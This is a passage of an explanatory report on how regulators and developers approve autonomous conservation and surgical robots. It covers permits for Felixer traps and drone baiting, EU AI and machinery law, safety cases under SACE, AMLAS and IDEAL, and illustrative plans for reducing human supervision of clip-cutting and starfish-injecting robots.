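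Victoria has authorised the Felixer only for feral cats and only on specified Crown land. Dempster reports in *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* that senior public land managers must obtain a permit from the state's agriculture department before they use it. The approval also carries conditions to protect native wildlife.

According to *Feral cat management tool*, users must complete an accreditation package before they receive cartridges, and must follow the APVMA's label and their state or territory's rules. The guidance stresses careful placement and monitoring to protect wildlife, livestock, pets and people.

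A single trial can require several approvals. For a trial in Western Australia, the state's conservation department (DBCA) lists approvals from its animal ethics committee, its feral cat working group and the Department of Health, as well as its risk assessment for the poison 1080 and a permit from the national pesticides regulator (APVMA).

These controls restrict where the Felixer stands, who loads it and which animal it may target. Local managers can also require protections for other species, such as the strict sensor setting. None of these conditions sets a limit on the share of shots that hit other animals.

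### Dropping bait or seed beyond the pilot's sight

A drone that drops bait on a remote island will often fly where its pilot can't see it, which aviation authorities treat as a separate risk. In Australia, the pilot must keep the drone in sight unless the Civil Aviation Safety Authority approves otherwise. To get approval, an organisation generally needs an operator's certificate and a risk assessment for the flight. Australian rules also forbid dropping anything in a way that endangers people, property or other aircraft.

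In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) under Part 107, which allows flights beyond the pilot's sight only by individual waiver. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes these waivers as few and complex to obtain. Operators who drop pesticide or seed for planting generally also need an agricultural aircraft certificate.

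The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace the waivers with a standard process for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, and would move responsibility from the pilot to the organisation. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* lists agriculture, aerial surveying and "civic interest" among the uses the rule would cover. Conservation work might fit any of these, depending on the final definitions.

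The FAA proposed the Part 108 rule in August 2025, reopened comments on collision avoidance and right of way in January 2026, and submitted a draft for White House review in July, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Operators still need waivers until a final rule takes effect.

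The European Union places low-risk flights in an "open" category that needs no prior authorisation. A drone in this category must stay in sight and may not drop anything, so a flight to drop bait or seed normally needs an authorisation in the "specific" category. The usual method for obtaining one is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA):

1. The operator describes the drone, the area, the route and the emergency procedures.
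2. The operator rates the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as keeping people out of the area can lower the rating.
3. The operator rates the risk of meeting a crewed aircraft.
4. The two ratings together give a level from I to VI. A higher level demands stronger evidence about the drone's design, its maintenance and the crew's training.
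5. The operator shows that the flight meets the requirements for that level and that the drone will stay inside its area, and the national authority decides whether to authorise it.

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) covers a drone flight's risks to people on the ground and to other aircraft, but not to wildlife. A light drone over an uninhabited island in quiet airspace would get a low risk rating, even if the island had the last breeding colony of a rare bird. EU member states can separately close such places to drones for environmental reasons.

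Pesticide and wildlife laws cover what happens after the drop.

| | Poison bait | Protected species |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The APVMA registers the product or grants a permit, and state law controls its use | A project likely to have a significant impact on a nationally listed species needs federal approval |
| United States | The Environmental Protection Agency registers the product, and users must follow its label | The Endangered Species Act generally forbids killing or harming listed animals without a permit |
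| European Union | Rodent poisons need authorisation under the law on biocides | The Habitats Directive bans deliberate killing of strictly protected animals and requires an assessment of projects that could significantly affect protected sites |

The label on a pesticide bait usually specifies how people may apply it, so approval for placing it by hand does not automatically allow dropping it from a drone. Ordinary seed needs no pesticide approval, although introducing a species may require other permits.

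Protected-species law gives authorities the best opportunity to examine a robot's identification errors, because it requires them to consider how the project affects particular animals. However, the laws in the table do not set an acceptable error rate.

### Whether the EU's AI Act applies

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, will rarely apply directly to conservation robots. An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, policing, border control and critical infrastructure, but not wildlife management or ecological restoration.

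The product route, which makes AI in surgical robots high-risk, is also unlikely to cover much of a conservation robot's software. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI defines a safety component in terms of danger to people or property. Software that keeps a robot from hitting a person could qualify, but software that distinguishes weeds from rare orchids probably would not, because its failure would not endanger people or, in most cases, property.

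The Omnibus also stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that this weakens protection for people who work beside such machines. The Commission must also take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for drones.

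### What the Machinery Regulation will require

The EU's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, will apply from 20 January 2027. It has specific rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. A weeding robot that drives itself through a nature reserve would be an example.

Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. It must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a danger. Its instructions must describe the areas where it is meant to travel and work. If software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available to authorities for a year.

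Where relevant, the machine must have a remote supervisory function. This gives a supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's work and alerts them when they need to intervene. The supervisor can use it only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate when the function is off. The regulation does not require anyone to watch continuously, and another provision requires manufacturers to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration. This is sensible because people are poor at watching for rare failures, but it means the supervisor relies heavily on the alerts to know when to intervene.

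An underwater robot without a live link could hardly meet these supervision rules, but they may not apply to it. The regulation excludes means of transport by air and on water, but not machinery mounted on them. It also excludes seagoing vessels, including the machinery on board. It is therefore uncertain whether a starfish-control robot, or only its injection arm, would be covered. The regulation does not cover drones themselves, but it might cover a bait dispenser fitted to one.

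Conservation groups and universities that build their own robots are not automatically exempt, because anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use counts as its manufacturer. The research exemption covers only machines designed for temporary use in laboratories, so it would not cover a field trial.

The regulation protects nature much less than it protects people. Its environmental requirements cover only machines that apply plant protection products, such as herbicides. These machines must deposit the product on target areas, minimise losses elsewhere and prevent drift, and the operator must be able to stop them immediately. The manufacturer has to test how evenly and accurately the machine applies the product, but the regulation sets no limit on how often the machine may target the wrong plant. The rules for self-driving machines cover wild animals only as obstacles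 that could endanger people, domestic animals or the machine's safe operation.

### Missing error rates, scattered reports and unclear liability

Because there is no error limit, each permit officer must decide how much error is acceptable. One officer could allow a robot that another would reject on the same evidence. Developers also can't know in advance how large a trial to run.

Incident reports go to different agencies depending on what happened. On the Great Barrier Reef, reports of harm to the ecosystem go to the park authority, and reports of collisions go to the maritime authority. Drone crashes are reported to the aviation authorities, and harm from a pesticide may be reported to a pesticide regulator. No common register collects these reports by robot or software version. If the same detector made the same mistake on reefs in Australia and Indonesia, the two operators might never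 learn of each other's case. The FDA's reports on medical devices have many flaws, but they at least let people search for one product's failures in one place.

The EU may partly close this gap. The Commission must carry over into machinery law the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include serious harm to the environment. But the duty would apply only to high-risk systems, and most species-recognition software is unlikely to be classified as high-risk.

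Responsibility for ecological damage is also difficult to assign. A patient injured by a surgical robot can sue, but an injured wild animal usually has no owner who can claim compensation. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority requires permit holders to carry public liability insurance and to sign a deed that protects the authorities from claims. These requirements determine who pays if somebody sues, but they don't ensure that anyone repairs the damage otherwise.

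Under the EU's Environmental Liability Directive, authorities can make an operator repair significant damage to protected species and habitats. The operator is liable even without fault if the damage comes from certain listed activities, including pesticide use. For other activities, such as planting coral, the operator is liable only if at fault or negligent. A few wrongly killed animals may not count as significant damage, but many such losses together could.

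Even when the operator is liable to the authorities for harm done by the robot, the cause may be the developer's choice of training images or the permitting authority's choice of site.

### The case for local permits

Local permits have advantages over a general approval because conservation projects are often small and differ greatly, and a robot's risk depends on where it works. For example, a national approval based on the Felixer's desert results would not have accounted for the danger to Tasmanian devils, while a local officer can ask which native animals live at the site.

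A general approval could also cost too much for a robot when only a few have been built. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority accepts that a lighter approach may suit low-risk operators with a good safety record. Approving operators individually can also work on a fairly large scale, since the FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) reports more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators.

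A local officer is better placed to judge the site than to judge the software. An officer who sees one starfish robot in ten years is unlikely to know how to test its detector, and the results from one permit may never reach the next officer. Every project then has to gather the same evidence again or go ahead without it.

Authorities could assess the machine once and each site separately. European regulators already do this for some higher-risk drone flights. The EU's aviation safety agency examines the drone's design, and a national authority then decides whether a particular operator may fly it in a particular place. For a pest-control robot, a shared technical assessment could report error rates by species and software version, and the local permit could set limits for the animals at that site.

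## Building the case for less supervision and releasing it in stages

Permission to sell a robot, or to run it on a reef, does not settle how closely a person must supervise it. The hospital, reef manager or developer has to decide this separately for each function, because a robot may be ready to place a clip without approval and still be unfit to choose where the clip goes. A workable procedure has seven steps:

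1. Name one function and write down what the person now does during it, such as approving, watching or correcting.
2. State the claim that would justify removing that work, together with the operating conditions.
3. List the ways the function could cause harm, and mark those that only the person now catches.
4. Set the limits before testing, including the highest acceptable rate of severe harm and the results that would end the test.
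5. Collect evidence in stages, beginning with tests that put nobody at risk.
6. Ask someone who did not build the robot to look for flaws in the case, then decide.
7. Release the function at a few sites, monitor it, and restore supervision if it breaks a limit.

The third step determines how good the software has to be. If the surgeon now stops three out of four of a robot's dangerous errors, the robot must make no more than a quarter as many before the surgeon can step back without adding to the risk. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) tells developers to account for human oversight when they set requirements for the software, and to allow for people's tendency to trust it too much.

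### What a safety case contains

Engineers record this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The nuclear, rail and aerospace industries already use safety cases, and the FDA has asked makers of infusion pumps to submit them.

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a robot will not cut the wrong tube during gallbladder removal. The developers break this into smaller claims that someone can test: the surgeon has exposed both tubes, the software picks the right one, and the blades close where the software selected. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as results on organs that the developers did not use in training. The developers also have to state what remains uncertain. If all the organs came from pigs, they must explain why the results should hold for people, or admit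 that they don't know whether they will.

Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its main parts: the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom, and the assumptions beside the claims that depend on them. A branch that ends without evidence is easier to spot in a drawing than in a long report.

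A safety case can be neatly diagrammed and still support a false conclusion. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists several criticisms of safety cases, including confirmation bias and a poor record of expressing uncertainty. The people who write the case usually want the robot approved, so they may look mainly for evidence in its favour. Paterson and colleagues' method reduces this risk by keeping the final tests independent of development. They also want testers to choose realistic cases that are likely to make the software fail. The software will fail more often in these tests than in ordinary use, so developers need a separate, representative sample to estimate the ordinary failure rate.

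### The York methods: SACE and AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building these cases. SACE covers a whole autonomous system, and AMLAS covers the parts that use machine learning. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into eight stages. The right-hand column shows how they apply to a robot that injects starfish.

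| SACE stage | What the robot's developers would have to settle |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | The reefs, depths and water clarity in which it will work |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Which decisions could do harm, and in what surroundings |
| 3. Safe operating concept | How the whole robot must behave, such as never injecting outside its permitted area |
| 4. Safety requirements | What this demands of the camera, the detector and the arm |
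| 5. Design | Whether the chosen design can meet those demands |
| 6. Hazardous failures | New dangers from the design, such as a needle that fails to retract |
| 7. Operation outside the context | How the robot notices that it has left its operating conditions, and what it then does |
| 8. Verification | Which tests, simulations or proofs show that it meets the requirements |

AMLAS applies when a requirement falls on learned software, here the starfish detector. Its six stages cover the detector's role in the robot, measurable requirements, training data, training, verification and installation in the finished machine. The second stage turns a goal such as "do not inject other animals" into a testable limit, for example the share of sea cucumbers the detector may label as starfish with the camera 1.1 metres above the reef.

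The seventh SACE stage deserves particular attention when human supervision is reduced, because the supervisor is often the first to notice that conditions have changed. A robot may not be able to measure the relevant condition directly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is allowed to operate only up to a certain intensity of rain and estimates the intensity from the speed of its automatic wipers. An underwater robot could use image contrast to estimate water clarity. Sensors are also slow and imprecise, so the robot should stop short of the true limit. A drone that can safely fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour might treat 12 as its limit.

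After a fault, a robot can sometimes continue with a narrower task. In SACE, developers can define a reduced operating domain, a tighter set of conditions that then applies. For example, a reef robot whose injection arm fails could go on surveying, and a surgical robot that loses one camera could hold tissue but not cut.

Neither method sets the acceptable level of risk. SACE starts from an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues show how hard that is to define by citing a British public consultation on self-driving cars, in which none of the three standards offered, such as being safer than the average human driver, won a majority. SACE also covers only the work before a system enters service. AMLAS was designed mainly for software that classifies things, so it suits a starfish detector better than a policy that generates movements. Other researchers have nevertheless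 applied it to software that recommends drug doses for sepsis, after clinicians and engineers jointly identified which treatments would be unsafe.

### What a mathematical proof can settle

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property in every situation its model covers, whereas testing samples only some situations. It works well for motion limits because engineers can write down a rule such as "the controller never commands a speed above 5 millimetres per second" and check it against every state the controller can reach. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle that includes this kind of evidence for its safety controller. A similar proof for a starfish robot could show that the controller never releases more than 20 doses between reloads.

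The proof applies to the real robot only to the extent that the model describes it accurately. If a worn motor moves faster than the controller commands, or a sensor reports the wrong position, the robot can exceed a limit that the model always stays within.

Recognition of anatomy is much harder to verify, because nobody can write an exact rule for which patterns of pixels show a bile duct. What researchers can sometimes prove is local robustness. For a classifier *f* and one image *x*, they show that

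*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ within a distance *ε* of *x*

so small changes to the image do not change the answer. But if the software has mistaken the bile duct for the cystic duct, the tube the surgeon means to cut, the proof guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on nearly identical images. The distance *ε* also has little practical meaning. As Hawkins and colleagues point out in AMLAS, knowing that a classifier tolerates pixel changes of less than 0.06 says little about how it will cope with rain. The same is true of smoke or blood. According to Paterson and colleagues, these proofs also take too much computing power for many of the large networks in industrial use.

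A developer can prove that the instrument moves slowly and stays within its boundary, but has to test whether it is approaching the right tube.

### The order of the evidence

The stages below are ordered from least to most risk for patients. Each has results that should stop a robot from moving to the next, because finishing a stage is not enough reason to advance.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | What should stop progress |
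|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Which errors could do serious harm, and what would catch them | How often they happen; dangers nobody thought of | A severe hazard that only a very fast human reaction could prevent |
| Simulation | Behaviour over thousands of runs, including rare emergencies | Whether real tissue behaves like the simulated kind | Unsafe movements, or results that physical tests contradict |
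| Bench and ex vivo tests | Whether the real robot can do the task on real material | Effects of bleeding, breathing and healing | An unexplained clip or cut on the wrong structure |
| Live animals | Performance with bleeding and movement; early healing | Performance on human anatomy; rare injuries | A severe injury, or a takeover that comes too late |
| Silent running | Whether the software makes the right decisions on real patients | What would have happened if the robot had moved | A decision to clip or cut the wrong structure |
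| First patients | Whether the procedure is workable and the surgeon can take over | Rare harm; whether it is better than usual care | Serious harm that the robot may have caused |
| Comparative trial | Whether patients do as well as with usual treatment | Very rare harm; results at unlike hospitals | More harm than the limit set beforehand |
| Long-term monitoring | Rare and late harm, and gradual decline | The cause, if there is no comparison group | Rising injuries or interventions, or missing reports |

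A useful hazard analysis is specific. SACE describes each hazard as a combination of a task, a state of the surroundings and a decision. For example, blood covers the artery while the robot is placing the second clip, and the robot continues. Developers can stage that situation in a simulator and then in an animal, whereas "the robot cuts the wrong tube" is too vague to test.

Simulation is the only practical way to test many combinations of conditions. If blood, fat, lighting, breathing and camera angle can each take four values, there are 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone could test on animals. Developers can make the simulator more realistic by feeding it recordings from real cameras or connecting the real robot's computer to it. They should judge the policy by what happens when it controls the simulated instruments, because a policy that closely predicts a surgeon's recorded movements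 can still behave unsafely.

Few systems have gone far beyond this point. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, by Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, reviewed 129 studies published up to May 2022 and found no clinical investigation in humans. Only four used live animals, all pigs. The rabbit appendectomies and the pig operations of 2025 and 2026 have since added to the animal evidence, but they involved only a few animals.

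### Silent running beside a surgeon

In silent running, also called shadow deployment, the software receives live images from a real operation and records what it would do, but controls nothing. The surgeon operates as usual and does not see the output. Afterwards, reviewers compare the software's decisions with what the surgeon did. Because the patient receives ordinary care, developers can collect thousands of cases at little risk. These cases include bleeding, scarring and unusual anatomy, which are absent from tests on pig organs removed from the body.

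Agreement with the surgeon is an imperfect measure of the software, because the surgeon may have made a mistake or the software may have chosen another safe place for a clip. Independent reviewers should judge the disagreements without knowing which choice was the surgeon's. They should also check a sample of the agreements, because software trained on recordings of surgeons may repeat their mistakes.

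The main weakness of silent running is that the software never has to deal with the results of its own movements. Each image it receives shows the result of the surgeon's last action, so the software's errors cannot build up. Silent running therefore gives much better evidence about whether the software can recognise a duct than about whether it can hold one.

The next step is to let the software advise a person, or act only after a person approves. Hawkins and colleagues' AMLAS guidance describes a hospital that tries out eye disease diagnosis software for six months while clinicians make the decisions and can override it. A surgical robot could similarly propose each clip and wait for the surgeon's consent. A starfish robot can first follow divers with its needle removed and record which animals it would have injected, and then propose injections for a person to approve.

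### IDEAL and the clinical stages

Surgical researchers have had their own staged framework since 2009, called IDEAL after its stages of idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains why surgery could not simply copy the way companies test drugs. The result of an operation depends on the skill of the surgeon and the team, developers keep changing the device during early use, and surgeons or patients who strongly prefer one treatment may refuse random assignment.

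Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, summarise how Marcus and colleagues adapted IDEAL to robots that contain AI:

- **Stage 0** covers the work before any patient. Developers test the AI components separately, then in simulation.
- **Stages 1 and 2a** are the first uses in people. The first involves fewer than ten carefully selected patients and the second a few more, while the team refines the procedure.
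- **Stage 2b** follows larger groups of patients at several hospitals. Surgeons use it to agree on which patients and outcomes a trial should study.
- **Stage 3** is a randomised comparison with a suitable alternative.
- **Stage 4** is monitoring after the robot has come into wide use.

According to *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*, the framework also calls for open records of every change to the device at the early stages. These records matter even more for a learned policy than for an instrument, because two versions of a policy can look identical from the outside. If the team retrains the policy after the fifth patient, the first five operations are evidence about the earlier version, which is no longer in use.

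Patient numbers alone are a poor measure of progress. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts the IDEAL framework to AI in radiology and neurosurgery, notes that developers may train an algorithm on millions of past observations and still have no evidence from live use. It recommends considering how varied the hospitals and patients were, and whether the algorithm was tested on old records, run on current patients without affecting their care, or used in live decisions.

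IDEAL is guidance, and companies can sell robots without completing it. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that only Intuitive, the maker of da Vinci, had reached full evaluation, after more than twenty years on the market. Most of the other platforms had published evidence only up to stage 2b. The review attributes this partly to competition, which can lead hospitals to adopt robots before they are fully evaluated. A robot that cuts by itself would expose patients to more uncertainty if it were sold on similar evidence, because the reviewed platforms mostly reproduce the surgeon's movements.

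### Counting interventions and setting limits

Guzman and colleagues propose strict monitoring for systems that can start irreversible actions by themselves, including monthly reports, a compulsory register of operations and automatic shutdown triggers. But their table leaves the numbers open, with trials of at least "X" procedures and reports of critical incidents within "X" hours, so someone still has to choose these values for each function.

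The intervention rate is a natural measure, but it can fall because surgeons are paying less attention. It can also rise because of unsafe overrides, which Hawkins and colleagues warn about in SACE. In an unsafe override, a person misunderstands what the system is doing, takes control and makes the situation worse. Reviewers should therefore watch the recordings and classify each intervention as necessary, precautionary or harmful. They should also look for moments when someone should have intervened but did not.

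SACE also warns of confusion about who is in charge during a handover. Before a trial starts, the team should agree on who may take control, how that person announces it, and what the robot does until the person is ready. Regaining steady control can take longer than simply reacting. The guidance cites experiments in which drivers who took over an automated car needed about 35 seconds to steer it steadily. Surgeons may be faster or slower, so developers have to measure how long surgeons take with the actual robot.

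### First decision: clipping and cutting in gallbladder removal

Suppose a later version of the robot in *SRT-H* asks the surgeon to approve each of its six clips and two cuts, and the hospital wants to know whether it can let the surgeon just watch instead. The numbers in the table are illustrative, except for the 0.15% benchmark, which is the rate of bile duct injury among low-risk patients in keyhole surgery, from *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*.

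| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Once a surgeon has exposed and identified the duct and artery, the robot can clip and cut them without approval, and injures the bile duct in fewer than 0.15% of operations |
| Operating conditions | Planned operations on low-risk adults; one duct and one artery, both in full view; no active bleeding; a named robot, camera, clip applier and software version |
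| Required evidence | 30 live pigs and 500 silent runs on patients without a wrong choice of tube; then 2,000 operations with approval of every step, at several hospitals, without a wrong clip or cut, proposed or completed |
| Permitted interventions | For any reason, in up to 5% of operations; to prevent a wrong clip or cut, none in the 2,000 |
| Stopping rule | All hospitals pause after any wrong clip or cut, even if the surgeon blocked it; one hospital pauses after five interventions in a block of 40 operations |
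| Restoring approval | At once if the view is lost or bleeding starts; everywhere after a pause, until the team has found and fixed the cause; after any software change; for the first 40 operations at a new hospital |

Most of the evidence in this plan comes from the approval stage. The robot shows what it would do, and the surgeon can refuse before it does harm, so the team can count dangerous errors without injuring a patient for each one. When counting, the team should assume that a surgeon who was only watching would have stopped none of these errors, because a cut may be over before anyone reacts. Twenty hospitals each performing 100 such operations a year could finish the 2,000 in one year.

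The count has two weaknesses. A surgeon who has approved thousands of correct proposals may approve a wrong one out of habit, so other surgeons should review a sample of the recordings. Correcting a small error early in an operation may also prevent a dangerous one later, so the count would not include it. The team would have to treat any operation with such a correction as missing evidence, or recreate the situation in an animal to see what the robot would have done.

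A stopping rule also needs checking before anyone relies on it. If the robot needs help in 5% of operations, it will reach five interventions in a block of 40 about 5% of the time by chance. Over the 2,000 operations, this would cause two or three unnecessary pauses. If the intervention rate rises to 15%, the rule will trigger in about three blocks out of four. A stricter rule would catch the deterioration sooner but cause more unnecessary pauses.

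Even after 2,000 clean operations, the hospitals should use a randomised trial to introduce supervision in which surgeons watch the robot without approving its actions. The trial can also measure overall complications and the length of the operation. Similarly, Guzman and colleagues want software that highlights anatomy during gallbladder removal to reduce bile duct injuries across several study sites, as well as recognise the anatomy accurately.

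Present evidence does not justify less supervision. *SRT-H* reports success on eight organs from dead pigs, which would not complete the first item of required evidence. The result does justify tests in live animals, and silent running could start at the same time because it puts no patient at risk. If later evidence supported less supervision, the change would apply only to clipping and cutting. The surgeon would still have to find and expose the two tubes, the stage at which misidentification is most likely to begin.

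### Second decision: starfish injection without approval

A reef manager faces a similar choice with a robot such as COTSbot, whose developers at first approved each injection. Under the proposed change, the robot would inject a batch of starfish by itself and people would check the photographs afterwards. The limits can be looser than in surgery, because a few wrong injections may be acceptable if the robot saves enough coral. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

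| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On listed reefs during an outbreak, the robot can inject without approval, and fewer than 1% of its injections hit another animal |
| Operating conditions | Tested depths and water clarity; starfish at least as common as in the approval trials; no protected species that resembles a starfish from above; 20 doses per batch |
| Required evidence | 300 proposed injections in a row that people judged correct, 30 on each of ten reefs; return visits to a sample of sites to look for dead starfish and other dead animals |
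| Permitted interventions | To prevent a wrong injection, none in the 300; for snags and technical faults, one in 20 dives |
| Stopping rule | The robot stops after two wrong injections in a batch, or one into a protected species |
| Restoring approval | On that reef after a stop; on all reefs if the same mistake could happen there; when starfish become scarcer than in the trials; after any software change; for the first 30 injections on a new reef |

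Three hundred correct proposals are enough to support a limit of 1% on the error rate if the proposals are independent. The robot would need about 80 hours to make that many if it found starfish at the rate at which divers killed them in 2025–26, a modest effort compared with 2,000 operations. But proposals on the same reef are not independent, and 30 correct ones on a single reef would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10% there. People should therefore keep checking every photograph after they stop approving injections.

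The stopping rule relies on that check. A robot that hits the wrong animal 1% of the time would make two or more mistakes in about 2% of batches, so the rule would rarely stop it unnecessarily. If the rate were 10%, the rule would stop the robot after the first batch about 61% of the time, and by the end of the second about 85%.

People who check the photographs must be able to recognise a mistake, so the robot should save one from before the injection, when the needle and disturbed sand do not hide the animal. A second person should judge a sample of the photographs without seeing the first person's answers. If the photographs are too blurred to judge, the reviewers should count them as missing evidence and keep the robot out of the water until the camera works.

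The published evidence does not yet justify the change, because COTSbot's developers have not released their records from the approval stage. If those records contain 300 consecutive correct proposals across enough reefs, made with the current software and camera, a manager could allow unapproved batches on those reefs. If the records are missing or come from an older version, the robot should repeat the approval stage. The operator would also need the marine park authority to accept that a robot out of contact still counts as attended.

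### Why updates and new sites reopen the case

A safety case applies to one version of a robot in one set of conditions, so AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment checks for every update. Even an update that leaves the training data unchanged can make a model less accurate. Paterson and colleagues give the example of engineers who compress a model, storing its numbers less precisely, so that it fits on a smaller computer. The engineers then have to rerun the safety tests on that computer.

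Gathering all the evidence again after every update would be impractical, since a company that retrained its policy each month would need 2,000 approved operations a month to meet the standard in the first worked example. The company can usually reuse the hazard analysis and any proof about a motion limit if the update does not affect them. It should repeat the recognition tests and the simulated operations in full, then run the new version silently while the old one remains in use. A change control plan can set these tests in advance. The surgeon should also return to approving each step for a fixed number of operations, because a retrained policy may fail where the old one did not.

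Staged release is impossible to manage if the robot learns while it works. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* reports that the SRT-H robot learns from spoken corrections. If a clinical robot learned this way during operations, each patient would be treated by a slightly different policy that nobody had tested. It would be safer to store the corrections, retrain the robot away from patients, and release the result as a new version.

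A new site raises the same problem even when the software is unchanged, because the surroundings differ. Another hospital may use a different endoscope, operate on sicker patients or position the instruments differently. On another reef, a harmless animal may resemble the starfish, much as Tasmanian devils resemble cats to the Felixer's sensors.

Some hazards appear only in use. Paterson and colleagues describe software for diagnosing prostate cancer that had already been through the AMLAS process. Clinicians using it then found that it could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the diseased tissue. The developers had not listed this hazard and had to revisit their original analysis. Monitoring should therefore count expected failures and also give staff a way to report unexpected problems.

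Going back to the previous software version helps only if the update caused the fault. If a new kind of clip caused it, both versions may fail. If the team doesn't yet know the cause, it should restore human approval first, because that protects the patient in either case. The hospital therefore has to keep enough trained surgeons to give that approval. If it has cut its staff on the assumption that the robot will work alone, it may have to cancel operations or keep using a robot it no longer trusts.

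### The cost of waiting for proof

Critics of such demands can point out that delay also does harm. Guzman and colleagues accept that both too much and too little regulation can hurt patients. A person whose nearest stroke specialist is hours away gains nothing from a rule that robots must match specialists, and starfish will go on eating coral while developers collect evidence. If a robot would prevent 100 deaths a year, 300 people it could have saved would die during a three-year trial. These deaths attract less attention than a death on the operating table, so regulators may give them too little weight.

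This argument assumes that the robot works, which the trial is meant to test. If the robot caused 100 additional deaths a year, the same delay would save 300 lives. Developers are usually optimistic about their own machines, and several robots in this field did much worse in physical tests than in simulation. Early release can also make a later randomised comparison harder to run, because surgeons and patients who have come to prefer the new treatment may refuse to take part.

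People can gather evidence about a robot while it does useful work under supervision. A surgeon who approves each clip still treats the patient, and a starfish robot that waits for approval still kills starfish. A mistake also does much less harm than it would without supervision.

This reply is fairly convincing for reefs. One person on a boat could approve injections for several robots at depths that divers cannot reach, so even supervised robots would add to what a control program can do. Managers could also begin with the reefs in the worst condition, where delay would do the most harm.

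The reply is weaker for surgery, because a surgeon must approve each step and many places lack surgeons. Supervised use in a large hospital does not at first help a town without a surgeon. Remote approval might help, but someone on site would still have to deal with bleeding or a broken connection. Regulators could accept a higher failure rate only where patients would otherwise get no treatment, as long as those patients know the rate is higher and the hospital reports every result. Without that restriction, hospitals that do have surgeons might use the less proven robot because it costs less.
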